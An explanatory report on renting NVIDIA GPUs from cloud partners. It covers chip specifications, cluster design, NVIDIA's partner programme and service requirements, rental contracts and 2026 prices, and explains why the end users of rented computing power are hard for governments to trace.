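# Renting AI chips through NVIDIA's cloud partners, and why rented computing power is hard to trace

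## The chips, the clusters and the companies between chipmaker and user

Most developers of large AI models rent chips from cloud companies, which install them in data centres and sell access over a network. NVIDIA, a US company, is the leading designer of these chips and runs a partner programme for cloud companies that rent them out. Renting lets a firm start a large project without building a data centre. It also separates the owner of a chip from the organisation using it, which makes it harder for governments to know who is building advanced AI.

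### What a GPU does

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires repeating the same arithmetic for every pixel. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, need much the same arithmetic. A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, and a computer runs the network by repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs.

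A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits, so makers quote one speed for 16-bit numbers and a higher one for 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. NVIDIA's published specification gives double that figure because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the method note of a research group that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips, uses the lower figure as its standard of comparison.

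The Blackwell series came next. NVIDIA gives figures for the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor, so the values for one GPU are half of those. The speeds below are for computation without sparsity.

| | H100 | One Blackwell GPU in a GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | about 5,000 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second | about 990 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
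| Memory | 80 GB | 186 GB |
| Speed of reading from memory | 3.35 TB per second | 8 TB per second |
| Link to neighbouring GPUs | 900 GB per second | 1,800 GB per second |
| GPUs that share the link | usually 8, in one server | 72, in one rack |

One Blackwell GPU does arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as an H100. NVIDIA advertises larger gains, thirtyfold for running the largest language models and fourfold for training them. Those figures are projections for large installations, and they depend on the wiring between GPUs as well as on the chip itself. The thirtyfold gain also depends on using a coarser number format.

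### Why large jobs need a cluster

The wiring between GPUs matters partly because of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. It would take thirteen H100s to hold the weights alone, so several GPUs have to work together on a single query.

Training needs far more GPUs. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, works through its own share of the data. Then they all exchange results so that every copy of the weights receives the same correction, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. In a design guide for its cloud partners, NVIDIA describes the servers as "communicating constantly among themselves and with storage systems". A GPU waiting for the exchange does no useful work but still has to be paid for.

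The fastest links between GPUs run only over short distances. Inside a GB200 rack, each GPU exchanges data at 1.8 terabytes per second, which NVIDIA puts at 36 times the speed of a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection. Data travels between racks over slower networks, and much of the skill in building a cluster (many GPUs joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job) is in keeping those networks from holding up the GPUs. Ten thousand GPUs in one building are therefore worth more to a developer than the same number spread across ten cities. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, writing that training large systems requires chips in the same place. Sastry and colleagues allow that training spread over many sites may become practical.

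Clusters are large. Sastry and colleagues calculate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, cooling and the network.

### Training, inference and the units for both

Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. NVIDIA (2026) told its shareholders that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload. The split can be more even inside a leading laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half inference and half research and training. The same GPUs can do either, so it is impossible to tell from a list of a company's hardware which it is doing.

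The size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual sum:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, and charge separately for storage and network traffic, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026).

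A GPU-hour is an hour of time on a particular chip, so a bill in GPU-hours is a poor guide to FLOP unless one also knows the chip's model and utilisation. For example, a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If a developer trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run at the reporting threshold would then take some 70 million GPU-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 H100s. The same number of Blackwell GPUs at the same utilisation would take about two months.

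### One GPU from factory to final user

NVIDIA designs the GPU, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes it. A server builder such as Foxconn or Wistron then fits it into a server. NVIDIA may not know directly where the GPU goes next, because many cloud companies buy from the server builder or a distributor. NVIDIA calls these buyers indirect customers and estimates its revenue from them using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, shows $42.3 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan in the year to January 2026. NVIDIA estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of that revenue was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

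The owner comes next, and may be the cloud company or a separate company that it sets up with outside investors. A lender may have a claim on the GPUs as security for a loan. The server goes into a data centre, often owned by a landlord who supplies space, power and cooling. The provider operates the GPUs and sells access to them. It may sell to a reseller, which sells the capacity to others. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its computing from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The tenant holds the rental contract with the provider, and the final user runs work on the GPUs. The tenant and the final user can be the same organisation, or there can be several companies between them.

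Shipping papers, and perhaps an export licence, cover the GPU's journey to the data centre, where it stays. After that, there are only private contracts and network traffic.

NVIDIA reports in its accounts that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of NVIDIA's revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI.

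*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that one company often fills several of these roles. Google is an extreme case: it designs its own AI chips, owns data centres, trains models, rents computing power to the AI developer Anthropic, and rents some from SpaceX. SpaceX has its own AI laboratory and also supplies computing power to Anthropic.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

A hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud companies. The term always includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sold storage and ordinary computing long before demand for GPUs surged. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius or Lambda.

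Sources differ on which companies count as hyperscalers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* groups Oracle with CoreWeave among the smaller providers, while Epoch AI counts it as a hyperscaler. Epoch AI also includes Meta, which has bought chips on the same scale but mainly for its own use. Under this broader definition, five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

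secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing, lists $60.1 billion of quarterly revenue from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from a group that combines AI clouds with industrial and enterprise buyers. Hyperscalers account for 56% of these sales, well below their share of all AI computing, partly because Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves. Revenue from the mixed group had almost tripled in a year. Neoclouds also get new hardware early. The same summary names CoreWeave and Nebius, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as companies already receiving Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

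### Four levels of service

What a customer rents can be anything from a bare machine to the answer to a question.

| Level | What the customer gets | Who controls the software |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Whole physical servers | The tenant, from the operating system upwards |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer on a server that others may share | The provider runs the layer that divides the server; the tenant controls everything inside its own machine |
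| Managed cluster | A working cluster that accepts jobs | The provider runs the operating system and the program that assigns jobs to GPUs; the tenant supplies the code, data and model |
| Model access by the request | Replies from a finished model | The provider runs the model and everything beneath it; the customer controls only the requests |

Providers' product names do not clearly separate these categories, and how much control a tenant has over a managed cluster depends on the contract. The division of control also affects how much of its customers' work a provider can see.

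A provider can divide one H100 into as many as seven parts, each with about 10 GB of memory, so seven customers may be using a single GPU at once. A company that rents bare metal can also install a model and sell access to it by the request, becoming a provider to customers who have no direct dealings with the operator of the servers.

Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" to mean a firm that offers hardware for customers to use flexibly, which excludes firms that sell only access to ready-made models. This definition makes sense for overseeing training, since a customer who can only send requests to a model cannot use the GPUs to train one from scratch. But it leaves out much inference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve other developers' models from their own data centres, and the developer of such a model may have no control over the GPUs that run it.

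### Why governments look to chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development for a government to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, and anyone with a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A large cluster is hard to hide because it fills an industrial building and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced ones.

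Lawmakers have acted on this reasoning. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Control through computing power may not stay effective. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone may download, have made such control partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a handful of large clouds. The argument is persuasive for small-scale use of existing models, but weaker for training new ones and for serving a model to millions of people, which still takes thousands of GPUs. Better algorithms are perhaps the harder problem. They reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold loses its meaning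 over time.

Because the provider keeps the chips it rents out, it controls who can use them. It can cut a customer off within minutes, which no export official can do to a GPU that has already left the country. But the provider has to know whom to cut off, and a customer can spread its work over several providers so that none of them sees how much computing power it uses in total.

Outsiders can see even less. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so these two companies, among the largest users in the world, would barely appear in a register of owners. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power from the electrical power that OpenAI had disclosed. It arrived at the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For Anthropic, it relied on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor,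 had guessed at Anthropic's capacity.

Counting who owns AI chips doesn't show who uses them, which matters most when a government is trying to keep chips from somebody. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The figure excludes smuggled chips and all the GPUs that Chinese companies rent abroad.

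## How NVIDIA's cloud partner programme works

Any company that can buy GPU servers can rent them out. Many that do belong to the NVIDIA Partner Network, a programme for businesses that sell, house or build on NVIDIA's products. Its category for cloud companies is called NVIDIA Cloud Partner. Members get technical help and introductions to customers, and NVIDIA gets some influence over how they build and run their clusters. NVIDIA could in principle use that influence to make them check who their customers are.

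### Joining, and the grades of partner

NVIDIA defines a cloud partner as a company whose main business is offering end customers hosted software and services based on NVIDIA products. The definition includes no minimum number of GPUs. Everyday use of the term is even looser. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has heard people use it for neoclouds in general.

NVIDIA publishes little about how companies join the programme. In *How to Become an NPN Partner?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company said it could not find an application form. Someone replied that NVIDIA invites its partners and does not take applications, but it is unclear whether that person spoke for NVIDIA.

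The network has three membership levels. Registered is the entry level in some categories, and its partners train their staff on NVIDIA's products and receive sales and marketing tools. Preferred partners work towards goals in areas such as training and revenue, and get further benefits in return. Vultr, a US cloud company, announced in November 2023 that it had reached Elite, the top level. NVIDIA's public description gives no figures for the goals, but it suggests that partners rise by investing more in NVIDIA's products and selling more of them.

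In October 2024 NVIDIA introduced a separate title, Reference Platform NVIDIA Cloud Partner, which partners can get only by invitation. It is for partners that operate large clusters, build them in coordination with NVIDIA and follow a design that NVIDIA has tested.

### What each side gains

A new provider has to get thousands of GPUs to work together. NVIDIA's specialists can install and set up the cluster on site, and partners can consult its engineers when something goes wrong later. NVIDIA also trains partners' staff.

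The programme also brings partners customers. NVIDIA keeps a public list of partners, and start-ups in its Inception programme can request free cloud credits from them, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA itself rents GPUs from some partners. Sweezy (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* that NVIDIA has also begun to combine credit support with revenue sharing for partners such as Sharon AI and Firmus.

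Early access to new chips is a less certain benefit of membership. NVIDIA calls CoreWeave and Nebius early adopters of Vera Rubin, but hyperscalers were also among the first to receive it, and NVIDIA does not list early supply as a benefit of the programme. Large orders may explain the two partners' early access just as well.

Partners that follow NVIDIA's recommended design buy its network equipment and management software as well as its GPUs. The partners also give NVIDIA a presence on six continents, often in countries whose governments want computing power under local control. Unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, most partners have no chips of their own to promote.

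### The reference architecture

NVIDIA's reference architecture sets out which servers, networks, storage and software to install in a partner's cluster and how they fit together, so that each partner doesn't have to design its own. A newer guide, *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs*, covers only clusters of GB300 racks, a later Blackwell design with 72 GPUs per rack. It is for partners whose tenants run finished models and sell access to them. Anyone can read the guide, but NVIDIA keeps the detailed hardware designs on a portal and decides who can see them.

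The servers are the bottom layer and must meet NVIDIA's certification requirements. NVIDIA recommends that the provider measure the speed of the links between GPUs and run the machines for 24 hours under a realistic load before using them for production. The provider must also keep a live inventory of every GPU, including its location, health, software versions and current workload.

Two networks connect the servers. The east-west network links the GPUs and carries the data they must exchange for training and large-scale inference. It uses either InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's version of Ethernet. Both let one machine read another's memory without interrupting its main processor. The north-south network connects the servers to storage, the provider's control systems and outside networks.

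The provider also uses the north-south network to keep tenants apart. On bare metal, the tenant controls the server's operating system, so the provider cannot rely on it to stop that tenant from reaching another's machines. NVIDIA addresses this with the BlueField-3 data processing unit, a small computer attached to the server that handles its network traffic. The unit enforces the provider's rules independently of the server, so a tenant can fully control its server without being able to change those rules.

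Storage comes from suppliers that NVIDIA has certified. Data should pass directly between storage and GPU memory. The provider has to encrypt each tenant's data separately and let tenants supply their own encryption keys.

The layer above the hardware is Kubernetes, an open-source program that places software on servers and restarts it when it fails. The provider installs and maintains one Kubernetes cluster for each tenant in each region. The tenant controls everything above Kubernetes, including the models and the program that assigns work to GPUs. NVIDIA's original architecture also included NVIDIA software for training and running models. The newer guide leaves more choice of software. Providers select their own distribution of Kubernetes and must not lock tenants into proprietary components for networking, storage or scheduling.

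### From DGX Cloud to Lepton

NVIDIA has also tried to rent out GPUs itself. DGX Cloud, which it launched in early 2023, offered companies a ready-made cluster with NVIDIA's software installed. For this service, NVIDIA rented its own chips back from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and neoclouds such as CoreWeave and sublet them, rather than building data centres.

DGX Cloud cost $36,999 a month per instance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*. Each instance was a server with eight GPUs, so this comes to about $6.30 per GPU-hour. NVIDIA could charge that more easily during the 2023 shortage than afterwards, when Amazon cut some of its prices for the same kinds of GPU by as much as 45%.

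Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away from its effort* describes two other reasons for customers to avoid DGX Cloud: poor integration with existing cloud tools, and support split between NVIDIA and the host cloud. The service also put NVIDIA in competition with the hyperscalers, its largest customers. In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that NVIDIA was using most of DGX Cloud's capacity for its own research. In December the site reported that NVIDIA had moved the DGX Cloud team into its engineering organisation, where it would mainly serve internal users.

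NVIDIA denied the September report of a change in strategy. Alexis Black Bjorlin, an NVIDIA executive, said DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep expanding, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*. Both accounts could be true, because NVIDIA's own researchers could have filled the service. NVIDIA kept renting computing power. Its multi-year agreements for cloud services stood at $26.0 billion in November 2025, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier, in results that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. NVIDIA attributed the agreements to its research and to DGX Cloud. In one deal, it leased back 18,000 GPUs for $1.5 billion over four years, or about $2.40 per GPU-hour if they run continuously.

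By then NVIDIA had another way to reach customers. In April 2025 it bought the start-up Lepton AI, and in May it announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers could find GPUs from many cloud providers. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) lists the first ten providers: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, GMI Cloud, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, SoftBank and Yotta. Together they were to offer tens of thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA later added Amazon, Mistral AI, Together AI and others.

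A Lepton customer gets a workspace in which it can train a model or serve one to users, with the same tools whichever cloud owns the hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Node Group*, either the customer connects GPUs that it already has or an NVIDIA account manager sets up a group of GPUs for it. NVIDIA's January 2026 revision of its introduction to Lepton mentions only the first option. Used that way, Lepton is less a marketplace than software for using GPUs that customers rent elsewhere. This matters for tracing because NVIDIA, as the seller of DGX Cloud, had a contract with each customer, but a customer that brings its own GPUs to Lepton already has its rental contract with another company.

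It is hard to judge how important Lepton is now. NVIDIA still had a page for the product in November 2026 and appears not to have announced its closure. But in September, NVIDIA's home page, *World Leader in AI Computing* (2026), listed DGX Cloud among its cloud services and left out Lepton. NVIDIA's 2026 account of its cloud partners does not mention Lepton either, and the company seems to have published no figures on how much Lepton is used.

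AMD, NVIDIA's closest rival in GPUs, also depends on outside clouds to rent out its chips. Some of these clouds, including Vultr, offer both companies' chips, so providers in NVIDIA's programme can also offer AMD's. AMD has also offered GPU time under its own name since June 2025 through the AMD Developer Cloud, mainly for developers who want to try its chips.

### What NVIDIA requires when it is the tenant

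In February 2026 NVIDIA (2026) published *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*, a specification for partners that want to sell GPU capacity to it. Version 2.4, from 1 September, added rules for day-to-day operations. Partners have to show that they can meet the service levels before NVIDIA will consider renting from them. NVIDIA also offers the document as a reference for the industry, and expects partners to provide the same services to all their customers. The main service levels are these:

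| Matter | Minimum that NVIDIA expects |
|---|---|
| Training speed | Within 5% of NVIDIA's target on every unit handed over, for example each 512 GPUs |
| Critical fault | A qualified person begins investigating within 15 minutes |
| Shared storage | Available 99.9% of the time |
| Metering of dedicated capacity | Accurate to within 0.1% a month |
| Metering of shared capacity | Accurate to within 0.5% a month |
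| Monitoring data | 99.95% of records available within 120 seconds |
| Security breach | Notice within 24 hours if severe or confirmed, otherwise within 72 hours |

An automatic reply does not satisfy the 15-minute rule. After responding, the provider must work around the clock until it has restored service or found a workaround. The programme also sets a standard for metering. A unit of 512 GPUs that runs for a whole 30-day month uses 368,640 GPU-hours, and on dedicated capacity the provider's count may be wrong by no more than about 370. The standard is meant to make billing accurate, but the count could also be evidence of how much a customer used.

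Other rules seem to come from NVIDIA's experience as a customer. NVIDIA will not accept notice of new servers by telephone, Slack or email; the servers must appear in an index that its software can query. The provider has to erase the drives and clear GPU memory between tenants. High-risk actions by the provider's staff require two people. The provider needs an outside auditor's report on its security, but NVIDIA accepts the basic grade, SOC 2 Type 1, in which the auditor examines the design of the controls on one date rather than testing them over several months.

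### How NVIDIA tests partners

NVIDIA checks some of these requirements with a set of automated tests called AI Cloud Ready, which cover functions such as networking and server management. It also uses the name for a scheme that validates the software partners install, so the label may belong to a software supplier rather than a cloud. Red Hat, a software company, has completed the scheme's first phase. A cloud that installs validated software can still configure it badly.

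Automated tests cannot cover every requirement. An earlier version of the requirements marked some items as impossible to test or outside the current tests, and NVIDIA still acknowledges that many operational promises take months or a breakdown to measure. For example, NVIDIA can confirm the 15-minute response only after something has failed. Where no test exists, providers grade themselves and a review follows.

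NVIDIA has a separate programme for speed, Exemplar Cloud, which it launched alongside Lepton. Clusters with identical GPUs can differ noticeably in performance. In July 2026 NVIDIA reported that it routinely sees gaps of 8% to 12% between partners' clusters and its own reference, with the same model and workload. If a cluster trains 10% slower, the tenant pays for about 11% more GPU-hours to finish the same job.

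To qualify, a provider runs NVIDIA's published benchmarks, a series of training jobs, on uniform hardware and shares the results. Nebius qualified by reaching at least 95% of the reference performance on every benchmark. Salivio (2026), in *Vultr named NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud after Blackwell tests*, reports that Vultr's test covered 11 models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on a cluster of 512 nodes, which would be 4,096 GPUs at eight per server. NVIDIA's own example of a test unit is 512 GPUs, so one of the two figures may come from confusing servers with chips.

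In 2026 NVIDIA listed six cloud partners as having Exemplar status: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Vultr and YTL. Yotta, an Indian provider associated with the launch, was not among them. Chowdhury (2026), in *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, announced that Nscale had joined the six in July. Microsoft (2026) reports the same status for its Azure cloud. The status applies to a particular kind of hardware and workload. Nebius and Nscale, for instance, earned it for training on GB300 racks, so it is good evidence about that use but much weaker evidence about their older clusters or about inference.

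### Customer identity and use

None of the requirements in version 2.4 obliges a provider to find out who its tenants are. NVIDIA does not ask partners to verify a customer's identity or ownership, to compare names with sanctions lists, or to ask what the GPUs are for. Nor does it ask them to report large or suspicious uses to NVIDIA or to a government. A few requirements come close to the subject:

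| What the provider must do | How far it helps to identify a customer |
|---|---|
| Keep logs of logins and other security events for at least 30 days | Shows which account acted and when, but not who is behind the account |
| Accept logins through the tenant's own identity system | The tenant vouches for its own users |
| Be able to load lists of embargoed places and hostile addresses into its network filters | Can block traffic by apparent location, which a user can disguise |
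| Report which account and project each server belongs to, and whether it is in use | Links hardware to an account |
| Monitor the health of servers without placing software inside tenants' work | Keeps this monitoring away from what the tenant is doing |
| Run "a defined onboarding and provisioning process" | Leaves open what the provider should ask a new customer |

A newly formed company could rent 512 GPUs on behalf of a developer in another country and give that developer's engineers accounts in the company's own login system. The provider could log every session, meter every GPU-hour and erase every drive when the rental ends, in full compliance with NVIDIA's requirements, without learning the developer's name.

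The live inventory in the GB300 guide is the closest thing to a record of use, because it includes each GPU's current workload. But its purpose is to manage the hardware, so the workload field might contain only a job number, which would not show whether the tenant is training a language model or simulating the weather.

The omission has an innocent explanation. NVIDIA wrote the requirements as a customer, so it doesn't need the provider to investigate it and, like other tenants, wants its work kept private. Partners may still check their customers because the law requires it, because a private agreement with NVIDIA does, or because they want to avoid unpaid bills.

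### What membership certifies

Lockwood describes the programme as a minimum guarantee that a provider follows NVIDIA's architecture and has experience running a cloud. That may overstate what ordinary membership guarantees, because NVIDIA publishes no technical conditions for entry and has referred to "NCPs who have implemented this architecture", which implies that others have not. Membership does reliably show that NVIDIA has accepted the company as a business partner. The Reference Platform title is stronger evidence of a sound cluster, since NVIDIA takes part in the design. Exemplar status is based on measured results.

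These labels cover machines and service, so a government cannot treat any of them as proof that a provider knows its customers. NVIDIA revised its requirements three times between February and September 2026, and it could add a customer check to the next version and refuse to rent from partners that fail it. That threat would matter most to partners that want to rent to NVIDIA. Enforcing the check would be harder, because NVIDIA cannot test it by running a benchmark, and a provider that grades its own checks has a commercial reason to pass itself.

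## Renting a cluster: contracts, prices and availability

A customer can rent a single GPU with a payment card in a couple of minutes, or tens of thousands under a five-year contract signed before the data centre is built. A provider needs to know a good deal about a customer who signs a five-year contract, but very little about one who rents a GPU by the hour. In 2026 a shortage has changed the terms of both kinds of deal, and many customers have struggled to rent any GPUs.

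### From enquiry to running job

Customers can make small rentals without talking to anyone at the provider. Massed Compute, a provider in NVIDIA's partner network, lets a customer open an account through its home page, *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, choose a GPU and have a working machine about 90 seconds later. The minimum rental is one hour and there is no contract. A whole physical server from the same company takes one to three days to set up.

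A cluster takes longer to rent. Suppose a start-up wants 512 H100s for a year. It begins by asking several providers for quotes, because they rarely publish prices for large commitments. Nebius, for example, gives them only through its sales staff, according to Spheron, which also rents out GPUs. The price depends on the number of GPUs, the length of the contract, the start date and how much the customer pays in advance. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks GPU rental, gives 25% as the typical prepayment for contracts of a year or more. Over a year, 512 GPUs come to about 4.5 million GPU-hours. At $2.74 each, a price for completed H100 rentals in October 2026, the start-up would pay $12.3 million, with $3.1 million due before the work starts. Someone has to sign the contract and pay from a bank account, so the provider learns at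 least a company name.

The provider then allocates particular servers to the contract, tests them and hands them over. The tenant is usually already paying rent while its engineers install software and run their own tests. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that some Amazon customers needed several engineers for weeks or months to get the network up to the speed of rival clusters. A delay like that could use up much of a three-month contract, though it hardly matters over three years.

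Metering starts when the provider hands over the cluster. Nebius counts use by the second and quotes its prices by the hour. Its bills used to list the parts of a machine separately. In October 2025, an hour on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, cost $2.668 for the GPU, $0.192 for 16 processor cores and $0.64 for 200 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Nebius gave these figures when it merged the three charges into one price of $3.50. A tenant with a reserved cluster also pays for idle hours, so its invoices show how much computing power it could have used, which may be well above what it did use.

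Clusters also break down. When one GPU fails during training, the whole job usually stops and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. Nanos and colleagues give a formula for the loss when no spare server is ready:

lost GPU-hours = (time to notice + half the time between checkpoints + time to restart + time to repair) × GPUs in the job

When a fault interrupts a 1,000-GPU job that saves a checkpoint every hour, the job loses an average of 30 minutes of work. If the provider needs 10 minutes to notice the fault and the job needs 15 minutes to restart, the failure wastes about 917 GPU-hours in total, or $2,500 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. If the job also has to wait 12 hours for a repair, the loss is about $35,000. Experienced providers avoid this wait by keeping 2% to 6% of their servers as spares. A contract that promises 95% uptime allows 18 days of failure a year without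 compensation.

Storage, network traffic and technical support add to the bill. Amazon's support charge starts at 10% of a customer's spending and falls to 3% for the largest accounts. Nanos and colleagues estimate that, at equal GPU prices, large training jobs cost 5% to 15% less with a top-rated provider than with one rated a step lower. SemiAnalysis, which published their study, produces the ratings, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. But the study also finds almost no difference for inference on single servers, where a failure stops only one machine.

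When the contract ends, the tenant copies its data out, sometimes for a fee, and the provider wipes the servers for the next customer. In 2026 many tenants have renewed instead.

### Types of contract

| Contract | Length and notice | Usual size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | By the second or hour; the tenant can stop at any time | One GPU to a few servers | A published rate that may stay the same for months |
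| Interruptible, also called spot or preemptible | The provider can take the GPUs back at short notice | Whatever is idle | Usually well below the on-demand rate, but can change within minutes |
| Reserved | Commonly three months to three years | A few servers to thousands of GPUs | Negotiated, often with a prepayment |
| Long-term offtake | Four or five years | About 24,000 GPUs or more | Negotiated |

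Interruptible rental suits work that can stop and resume, such as processing a large batch of documents. Amazon has long given its spot customers two minutes' warning before it reclaims a server. In June 2026 an H100 at Nebius cost $3.85 an hour on demand and $2.15 if Nebius could reclaim it, according to *Nebius GPU rental pricing*. The discount depends on idle GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in the spring, when almost no GPUs were idle, customers competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s, a Blackwell model. That was about twice Nebius' June on-demand price for a B200.

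Providers seldom change their on-demand rates. They wait until nearly all their GPUs are busy or too many are idle, then change the price in one step. The share of GPUs in use is therefore a better sign of demand than the advertised rate.

Reserved contracts used to be clearly cheaper than renting on demand. In July 2024 Nebius charged $3.50 an hour for an H100 without a commitment and as little as $2.12 with one. In December 2025 Lambda charged $2.49 on demand and $1.99 reserved, according to Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a price survey by a data-centre contractor. Most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year and prefer two or three years.

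AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year deals. They usually rent bare metal and have a say in the design of the cluster, including its network and storage. The provider can borrow against the contract to pay for the chips.

Most spending on rented GPUs is under contracts of six months or more. This makes computing power somewhat easier to trace, because a signed contract and a large prepayment leave records. Hourly rentals let a customer stay closer to anonymous, but it would have to assemble a large cluster from whatever GPUs were available. The bigger difficulty in tracing is that the company that signs the contract may not be the one that uses the GPUs.

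### Brokers, marketplaces and subleases

Several kinds of company act as intermediaries between providers and customers. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes a 2025 list of 131 GPU clouds that included brokers, platforms and aggregators as well as companies with their own hardware.

A broker introduces a customer to a provider, who then sign a contract with each other. SemiAnalysis brokers some deals, so it knows prices first-hand but also has a stake in the market it describes. A marketplace such as Vast.ai lists machines from many owners and handles the payments. An aggregator lets customers use GPUs from several clouds through one account. NVIDIA's Lepton, at least as first announced, combined features of a marketplace and an aggregator.

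In a sublease, a tenant rents out some of the capacity it has rented. SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. Tenants can profit from subletting when prices rise. A company that reserved H100s at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 could have sublet them for $2.35 by March, if its contract allowed it.

Hyperscalers do something similar on a much larger scale. When a neocloud wants to build a cluster for an AI laboratory, lenders may doubt that the laboratory can pay for five years. A hyperscaler can sign the contract instead and resell the capacity to the laboratory, keeping a share of the revenue. The neocloud can then borrow on the hyperscaler's credit. The neocloud's records list the hyperscaler as the tenant, although the laboratory may be the only one using the machines.

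Each extra company in the chain adds a contract and often a separate set of customer records, and no single company needs to hold all of them.

### What a GPU-hour costs now

Two measures of the H100's hourly rental price in mid-October 2026 differed by 79 cents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals from neoclouds on 16 October and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised on-demand rates in the week of 12–18 October.

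The $2.74 figure comes from an index that gives more weight to larger rentals and adjusts extreme values. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 listings from 34 providers, so a small provider's listing counts as much as a big one's. Customers who rent a lot usually pay less, which would explain part of the gap even if every provider charged exactly what it advertised. The 22% gap therefore doesn't show that customers can generally bargain that much off the advertised rate.

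EconoTimes named neither index. The $2.74 may come from the Ornn Compute Price Index, which is built on real trades, according to Ornn AI's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy*. Financial firms have had access to that index on Bloomberg terminals since April, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market* (2026). The figure is unlikely to come from SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines advertised prices with a survey and includes hyperscalers.

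Advertised hourly rates vary widely. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 on demand. Spheron's comparison of providers found that in October Runpod charged $2.89 for an H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot and $3.99 for the SXM version, which has the fast links that clusters need. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which collects listings, showed an H100 for only $0.158 in September. That would barely cover the electricity, so it was probably an error or an offer with unusual conditions.

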